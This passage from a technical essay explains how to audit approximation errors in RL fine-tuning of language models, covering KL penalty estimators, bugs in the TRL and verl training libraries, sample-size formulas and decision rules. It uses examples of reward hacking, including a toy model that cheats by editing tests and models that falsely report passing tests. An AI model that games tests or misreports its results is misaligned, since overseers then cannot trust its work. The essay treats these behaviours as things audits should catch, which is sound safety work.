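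There also seems to be no experiment that combines a reward model ensemble with a faulty KL gradient. The two would probably make each other worse. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, ensembles prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small KL penalty, so they would probably fail to prevent it if the faulty gradient made the penalty inactive. If the ensemble consisted of LoRA members whose predictions were too similar, its uncertainty would also be a poor indicator of policy drift.

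## How approximation errors can be audited

Approximation errors can cancel or mask one another, so a well-behaved model doesn't prove that each part of its training worked as described. An *audit* here means a procedure that could have revealed an error if one had been present. The reward rises even when the KL penalty does nothing, so checking that it rises doesn't audit the penalty. Auditors can test an audit by breaking the code on purpose, for instance by moving the k1 estimator into the loss, and confirming that the audit's result changes.

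| Method | What it needs | Cost | Approximations it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an exact gradient | A model small enough to solve | Minutes of computing | KL estimates, importance ratios, hypergradients |
| Identities that must hold | Samples and their probabilities | Almost nothing | Sampled gradients, importance ratios |
| Exact reference run | A version without the approximation | One or more extra training runs | Mismatch, low-rank adapters |
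| Refinement sweep | A setting that controls accuracy | Several runs | Adapter rank, ensemble size, unrolling, sample count |
| Known synthetic reward | A task where the auditor defines quality | One or more runs | Reward ensembles, KL penalties |
| Independent reimplementation | A written specification and a second program | Programming time and a second run | Anything the specification covers |
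| Planted behaviour | A starting model with a known fault | A short fine-tune and a run | Adapters, data selection, safety training |

### What each method can miss

On a toy model, an auditor can compute the exact gradient by summing over every possible response, then compare it with the gradient the code returns. Shah and colleagues did this for KL estimates, and Sanu and colleagues did it for hypergradients. The comparison catches mistakes in a formula, but not errors that come from rounding, long responses or a large network.

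An audit can check identities, which are averages with a known value. The average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses is zero. The average of the importance ratio p/q, the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's, is 1 over the sampler's responses, provided that the sampler can produce everything the trainer can. A departure larger than sampling noise reveals an error, but a match doesn't rule one out. For example, when the trainer recomputes the sampler's log-probabilities, GRPO's ratios all start at exactly 1 even though a different engine generated the text.

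The ratio test can also miss rare responses. Suppose the trainer would use a trick in 1% of responses and the sampler would use it in 1 of 100,000. A sample of 10,000 responses from the sampler probably doesn't contain the trick. In that case the average ratio is 0.99, which looks like a pass.

According to *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026), the tool TrainCheck infers rules that training should obey and checks them during a run. If it inferred its rules from code that already contained an approximation, it might fail to flag that approximation.

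In a refinement sweep, the auditor makes the approximation more accurate in stages and checks whether the result converges. The result may still converge to the wrong value. For example, adding ensemble members doesn't remove the error they share, and if the KL estimator k3 is used in the loss, drawing more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong gradient.

A sweep can also appear to converge before it has. In the earlier hypergradient example with two weights, the exact answer is −2. Unrolling 25 steps gives +0.854 and unrolling 50 gives +0.848. An auditor who stopped there would see a change of less than 1% and accept an answer with the wrong sign. Doubling the number of steps four more times gives 0.71, 0.46, 0.01 and −0.65.

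An exact reference run comes closest to measuring the harm an approximation does, because it produces the model that developers would have had without it. VeXact provides such a run for training-inference mismatch, as full fine-tuning does for LoRA. The comparison can still miss an error that another approximation hides, as rank-16 LoRA hid the absence of a KL penalty.

With a synthetic reward, the auditor knows the true quality of each response and can measure over-optimisation without human raters. But the result covers only the flaws the auditor built in. For instance, randomly flipped labels make an ensemble look safer than it would be with real human biases.

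An auditor can also plant a behaviour that training should remove, for example by fine-tuning the starting model to give dangerous advice whenever a prompt contains a certain word. If safety training removes the behaviour with full fine-tuning but not with a low-rank adapter, the adapter probably caused the failure. Privacy audits use planted records in a similar way. Removing the behaviour is weaker evidence than failing to remove it, because a behaviour added by a short fine-tune may be easier to remove than one learned in pretraining.

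### Comparing independent programs

In *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*, Tran and Dang (2026) ran the same LoRA fine-tuning of a small Qwen3 model on 168,574 medical questions twice, once in PyTorch, the standard deep-learning library, and once in numbat, a library written from scratch in another language. They compared the two libraries' arithmetic, the weights each had loaded, the tokens each produced from the same record, and the loss on held-out text at 42 points during training. Before training, the two losses agreed to six decimal places. During training, they differed by 0.134% on average, and the sign of the difference changed 12 times, as one would expect from noise.

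The comparison exposed 17 faults that had gone unnoticed during development with a single program. The most damaging, a mismatch in how the programs formatted the medical text, moved the held-out loss by 0.15, roughly 500 times as much as the arithmetic faults did. Five of the 17 caused an outright failure. Tran and Dang warn that two different models can have the same average loss.

Comparing code with a second, independent implementation shows whether it matches its specification, but can't reveal a flaw in the specification. For example, two teams that faithfully implement GRPO's published pseudocode will both follow the wrong KL gradient.

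Comparison can even spread an error. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports an error in how TRL, Hugging Face's training library, implemented DeepSeek's corrected KL penalty. One line replaced each token's importance ratio with an average over the whole response. The loss fell normally, and the error was found only when a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's specification.

Liger-Kernel, a library of faster training code, previously used each token's own ratio. A contributor who took TRL as the standard changed it to use the whole-response ratio wherever TRL did, then made the same change in the reference code that Liger-Kernel's tests rely on. The copied behaviour appears to be what Bajaj describes as a bug. If so, agreement between the two libraries and a passing test both hid it.

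In another case, comparison with the standard code helped. Liger-Kernel (2026) had no way to apply the usual correction for training-inference mismatch, and its gradients were about 100 times as large. Such results hold only for particular software versions. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) traced bugs to two training libraries, DeepSpeed 0.18.9 and OpenRLHF 0.9.10, and reran supervised fine-tuning with both to reproduce the bugs.

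### A worked audit of the KL penalty

Suppose a team trains with GRPO in verl, a widely used library, and describes its penalty as KL(π ‖ π_ref) over whole responses. The auditor starts with the function that computes the penalty and checks five things:

- which formula it uses
- whether the result enters the reward or the loss
- whether β is above zero
- whether a token's gradient includes the log-ratios of later tokens
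- which policy wrote the samples

The function in verl's documented source code offers k1, k2 and k3. It also lists an exact sum over the vocabulary, but choosing that option raises an error. The k3 branch caps the estimate at 10 per token, a limit that is not part of the k3 formula. k3 exceeds 10 when a token is more than about 13.6 times less likely under the policy than under the reference. Above the cap, automatic differentiation returns a gradient of zero, so if the policy samples such a token, the penalty does nothing to restore its probability.

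This cap would change the result in the earlier example of a model that answers either honestly or with a trick. With k3 in the loss and β = 0.05, the model ended up using the trick 95% of the time. With the cap, the penalty almost disappears once that rate passes about 93%, and the rate rises to 100%.

Next, the auditor builds a toy that has an exact gradient. In this invented one, the model's first token decides whether to run a program's tests. If the model runs them, its second token decides whether to cheat by editing them. The reference runs the tests half the time and cheats in 1% of those cases. The policy also runs them half the time but cheats more often. Let a be the policy's log-odds of running the tests, and b its log-odds of cheating once it does. With p and q as the two probabilities, the exact gradient is

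∂KL/∂a = p(1 − p) D

∂KL/∂b = p q(1 − q) [ log(q/0.01) − log((1 − q)/0.99) ]

where D is the KL divergence of the second choice alone. The toy has only three possible responses, so the auditor can run each one through the training code and weight the gradients by the responses' probabilities, without any sampling.

| Version | a, when q = 50% | b, when q = 50% | a, when q = 99% | b, when q = 99% |
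|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, and k1 in reward | 0.404 | 0.574 | 1.126 | 0.045 |
| k2 in loss, token by token | 0 | 0.574 | 0 | 0.045 |
| k3 in loss | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.490 |
| k3 in loss with verl's cap | 0 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.005 |
| k3 in reward | 0.404 | 0.329 | 1.126 | −0.445 |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive number means the penalty lowers the log-odds. The three versions with k2 or k3 in the loss never discourage running the tests, even though running them leads to the cheating. k3 in the reward looks tolerable at 50%, but at 99% it pushes the model to cheat more often when it runs the tests. The auditor should therefore test several policies, including some far from the reference.

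A direction test measures the cosine similarity between the computed gradient and the exact one. For k3 in the loss, the similarity falls from 0.82 at q = 50% to 0.04 at q = 99%. For k3 in the reward, it is still 0.91 at q = 99%, even though the gradient's component for cheating has the wrong sign. The cosine over all the weights can therefore be high even when the gradient is wrong for the behaviour that matters for safety.

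A more specific test uses a formula from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which estimates how the probability of a reward hack changes with the weights:

ĥ = (1/n) Σ ∇log π(y) / ρ(y)

Here n is the number of sampled responses. The sum covers the responses that a checker confirmed as hacks, and ρ(y) is the chance that the checker would have examined response y. The dot product of ĥ and a small proposed update predicts how much the update will change the hack rate. The estimate works only if the sample contains some hacks. In the toy example, the intended penalty lowers the overall rate of cheating 4 times as fast as k3 in the loss does when q = 50%, and 115 times as fast when q = 99%.

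### How many samples reveal a bias

A real language model has too many possible responses to enumerate, so the auditor has to separate bias from noise. Let s be the standard deviation of a measurement on one response, and b the smallest bias worth finding. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of finding a bias of that size needs about

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² s² / b² ≈ 10.5 s² / b²

responses. Halving the bias that the test must find quadruples the number.

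If the auditor did sample from the toy, the cheating component of the correct gradient would have an s of 0.81 at q = 50%. Finding a 5% bias in that component would take about 8,400 responses, and finding a 20% bias would take about 520. The toy check by Shah and colleagues used 200,000 sequences per version, enough to find a bias of about 1% here.

Pairing reduces the number of responses the audit needs. The auditor runs the same responses through the current code and through k1 in reward, and measures the difference for each one. Finding the error of k3 in the loss then takes 42 responses.

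A real gradient has billions of components, so the auditor first reduces it to one number. The auditor uses one batch to choose a direction, such as the average difference between the two versions, and takes measurements along it from fresh batches, because using the same batch for both would make noise look like bias. If s is 50 times b, the test needs about 26,000 responses. In the direction test, noise lowers the cosine between any two sampled gradients, so the auditor should also compare two batches run through the same correct code and treat that cosine as the ceiling.

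### A short paired run and a decision rule

A wrong gradient may have little effect on the trained model, so the audit also needs training runs. The first pair uses a harmless behaviour whose correct rate can be calculated. Suppose the reference model begins 1% of its answers with a particular word. The auditor adds 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer begins with that word, sets β to 0.2, and trains until the rate stops changing. The exact solution multiplies the odds by e^(0.5/0.2), or about 12, so with a correct penalty 11% of answers should begin with the word. With k3 in the loss, the rate would be 61%, and with an inactive penalty it would be 100%.

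For this test, the auditor has to switch off GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because the division changes the size of the reward. To check whether training has lasted long enough, the auditor can start one run from a model that almost never uses the word and another from a model that often does. Both should reach the same rate. This test can't reveal the missing effect on later tokens, because the reward depends only on the first token, but the toy covers that error.

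The next pairs of runs use the team's real reward. In each pair, one run uses the current code and the other uses k1 in reward, with the same prompts and random seed. The auditor records a task score, the divergence from the reference on fresh responses, and a safety measure, such as how often the model falsely reports that its code passed the tests. The same β can restrain the two versions differently, so the auditor needs to run each version at several values of β to compare models that have drifted equally far from the reference.

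Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 3,100 graded responses per version. Graders can save effort by checking a larger share of the suspicious responses and correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling, as *Verifier Errors in RLVR* does. Suppose they check all 1,000 suspicious responses and find 60 failures, then check a random tenth of the other 9,000 and find 9. The estimated total is 60 + 9 × 10 = 150 failures, or 1.5% of all responses.

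More responses per run don't make up for too few runs. If the difference between paired runs varies by as much as the smallest difference that matters, the formula gives 11 pairs. A team that can run only three pairs may well get an inconclusive result.

The team should fix the decision rule before seeing any results. With a margin of 1 percentage point, it could be:

| 95% interval for the increase in failures | Toy gradient right | Toy gradient wrong |
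|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 1 point | Keep the code | Keep it, but correct the description and repeat the audit after any change |
| Includes 1 point | Run more pairs | Switch to the correct gradient or run more pairs |
| Entirely above 1 point | Look for another cause | Replace the code, whatever the task score |

The task score decides only between versions that pass. Otherwise a penalty that does nothing could win.

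### Why logs and behavioural tests are not enough

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page lists the metrics TRL logs during training, including rewards, response lengths, entropy, how often clipping takes effect, and the KL divergence from the reference model. None of these metrics measures the difference between the computed gradient and the intended one. TRL logs the KL divergence only if β is above zero, and β is zero by default, so teams that keep the default don't get this measure of drift.

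Better logs help with some errors. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that the KL monitors stayed nearly flat early in the decline under recomputation but rose under bypass, which uses the sampler's own probabilities. swift's *training inference mismatch* page documents a log that compares the trainer with the sampler directly. Logs help only if someone acts on them. *Rollout Cards* (2026) lists a verl fault in which the sampler returned empty responses and training continued.

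Bajaj argues that no measurement during training could have revealed the TRL error unless it was compared with an outside specification. That seems right for the loss, reward and benchmark scores. A toy test would have caught the error, but only because whoever wrote the test would have had to work out the correct gradient.

Behavioural tests can't replace gradient audits, because they sample only a small part of what a model does. If 3,000 test prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 100,000 failures a day for a model that answers 100 million requests a day. The intended KL penalty also restrains rare behaviour much more than k3 in the loss does. But a failed gradient test isn't always a safety problem, and the decision rule above allows for this. Users encounter a model's behaviour, not its gradients, and k3 in the loss trains stably even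 though it would have failed a gradient audit.

A behavioural test also covers only one finished model, and developers keep changing how they train. If using adapters hides the fact that a team's penalty has no effect, the team's models will pass every behavioural test until it switches to full fine-tuning. The toy test would have revealed the problem in minutes, before the switch.

### From small models to large ones

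An error in a formula affects small and large models alike. When the k1 estimator of KL divergence is used in the loss, its average gradient is zero for both a toy model with three responses and a model with a trillion weights, because the algebra doesn't depend on size. The amount of harm measured in a small model is a less reliable guide to the harm in a large one. Training on insecure code with LoRA made a 32-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned but had little effect at 7 and 14 billion, so auditors who tested only the smaller models would have concluded that the method was safe.

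Response length can matter as much as model size. NVIDIA (2026) reports that a small mismatch per token shrinks whole-response importance ratios to nearly zero beyond about 9,000 tokens, which cuts the effective learning rate by a factor of 10 to 50. A steady gap of 0.0003 per token would reduce the ratio to only 0.86 after 500 tokens but to 0.07 after 9,000, so an audit that used short responses to save time would miss the problem.

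Some tests can be run on the full-size model. Comparing two versions of a gradient on a saved copy takes a few extra gradient calculations and no training run, so a team can repeat the comparison as the policy moves away from its reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends two checks before using any shortcut that changes the sampler's probabilities: the KL divergence per response and a short evaluation on held-out problems. When its sampler stored weights in a compressed format called AWQ, the divergence was 6.86 and 18.6% of token ratios fell outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The compressed sampler was also about 5% slower.

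A team could therefore run the toy test once per code version, do the paired runs at two or three model sizes and response lengths, and make the gradient comparison on the full model. If the harm grows with model size or response length, a pass on the small models is weak evidence that the large model would pass.

### What frameworks and developers disclose

Framework documentation covers the value of an estimate more carefully than its gradient. PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* page states that k3 is unbiased only on tokens sampled from the distribution in question, and that on other tokens it estimates neither the forward nor the reverse KL divergence. It adds that two of the library's training losses use the same approximation for their KL penalties. It doesn't mention that differentiating an unbiased estimate can give a biased gradient, which matters because training uses the gradient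 of the loss.

Hugging Face's page on TRL gives the k3 formula, explains why β is zero by default, and warns that training-inference mismatch biases the gradient. TRL offers DeepSeek's correction for the KL penalty but leaves it off by default. The page contradicts itself about how TRL corrects for the mismatch. In one place it describes the default as truncated importance sampling, which caps large ratios, but the actual default setting discards every response whose ratio exceeds 3. A reader who relies on the page might not know which of the two a paper means by "TRL defaults".

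The verl project has an option that addresses the gradient. Its *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* page explains that adding a plus sign to an estimator's name, as in "k3+", keeps the estimator's value but uses k2's gradient, which the page calls unbiased. But the option had never worked, because every name with a plus sign crashed at the first training step that used the KL, as MaxwellJryao (2026), in *[algo] fix* reported. The repair, which verl adopted in April 2026, includes an automatic test that k3+ has the same gradient as k2.

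That test is a small gradient audit that would catch the fault if it returned. But it checks against k2 rather than the exact gradient, so code that ignores later tokens would still pass. MaxwellJryao's description also gives a sample command that puts k3+ in the reward. The code treats the estimate there as a fixed number and never differentiates it, so the plus sign has no effect and the command uses ordinary k3 in the reward. Shah and colleagues' models collapsed with k3 in the reward, although their β was much larger than the command's 0.001.

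An algorithm's name doesn't identify the computed objective either. *Rollout Cards* counts five incompatible variants of GRPO in a single TRL configuration file and finds that defaults differ silently across TRL, verl and OpenRLHF.

Developers' reports can leave out settings that an auditor would need. DeepSeek published its correction to the KL gradient, but TRL's *Paper Index*, which gives settings for reproducing published methods, notes that the paper doesn't specify β, the weight on the KL penalty. Without β, a reader who knows the estimator still can't tell how strongly the penalty restrained the model. TRL uses 0.001, the value from an earlier DeepSeek model. For GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses whole-response ratios, Hugging Face cites a GitHub comment as its source for a KL penalty of zero.

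To let others repeat the KL audit, a developer would have to state in a report or system card which estimator it used, whether the estimator was applied in the reward or the loss, the value of β, any caps, how it treated later tokens and old samples, and the library versions. This would take a few lines and reveal little about the model's design.

### Outside auditors and training code

An outside auditor who can only question the finished model can't perform most of these tests. OpenAI found its chain-of-thought fault by scanning past training runs, which nobody without those records could have done. The outside audits that US companies committed to in late 2026 can reveal such errors only if the auditors get access to training code, settings and saved copies of the model, or can have the company run tests on them. Reviewing safety policies or the model's answers would not be enough.

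A company could let an auditor run the toy test without sharing its code or the model's weights. The auditor would send the company a table of token probabilities and rewards, the company would return the gradients that its training code computes from them, and the auditor would compare these with the exact values. The auditor would still need evidence that the company had tested the same code, with the same settings, that trained the released model.
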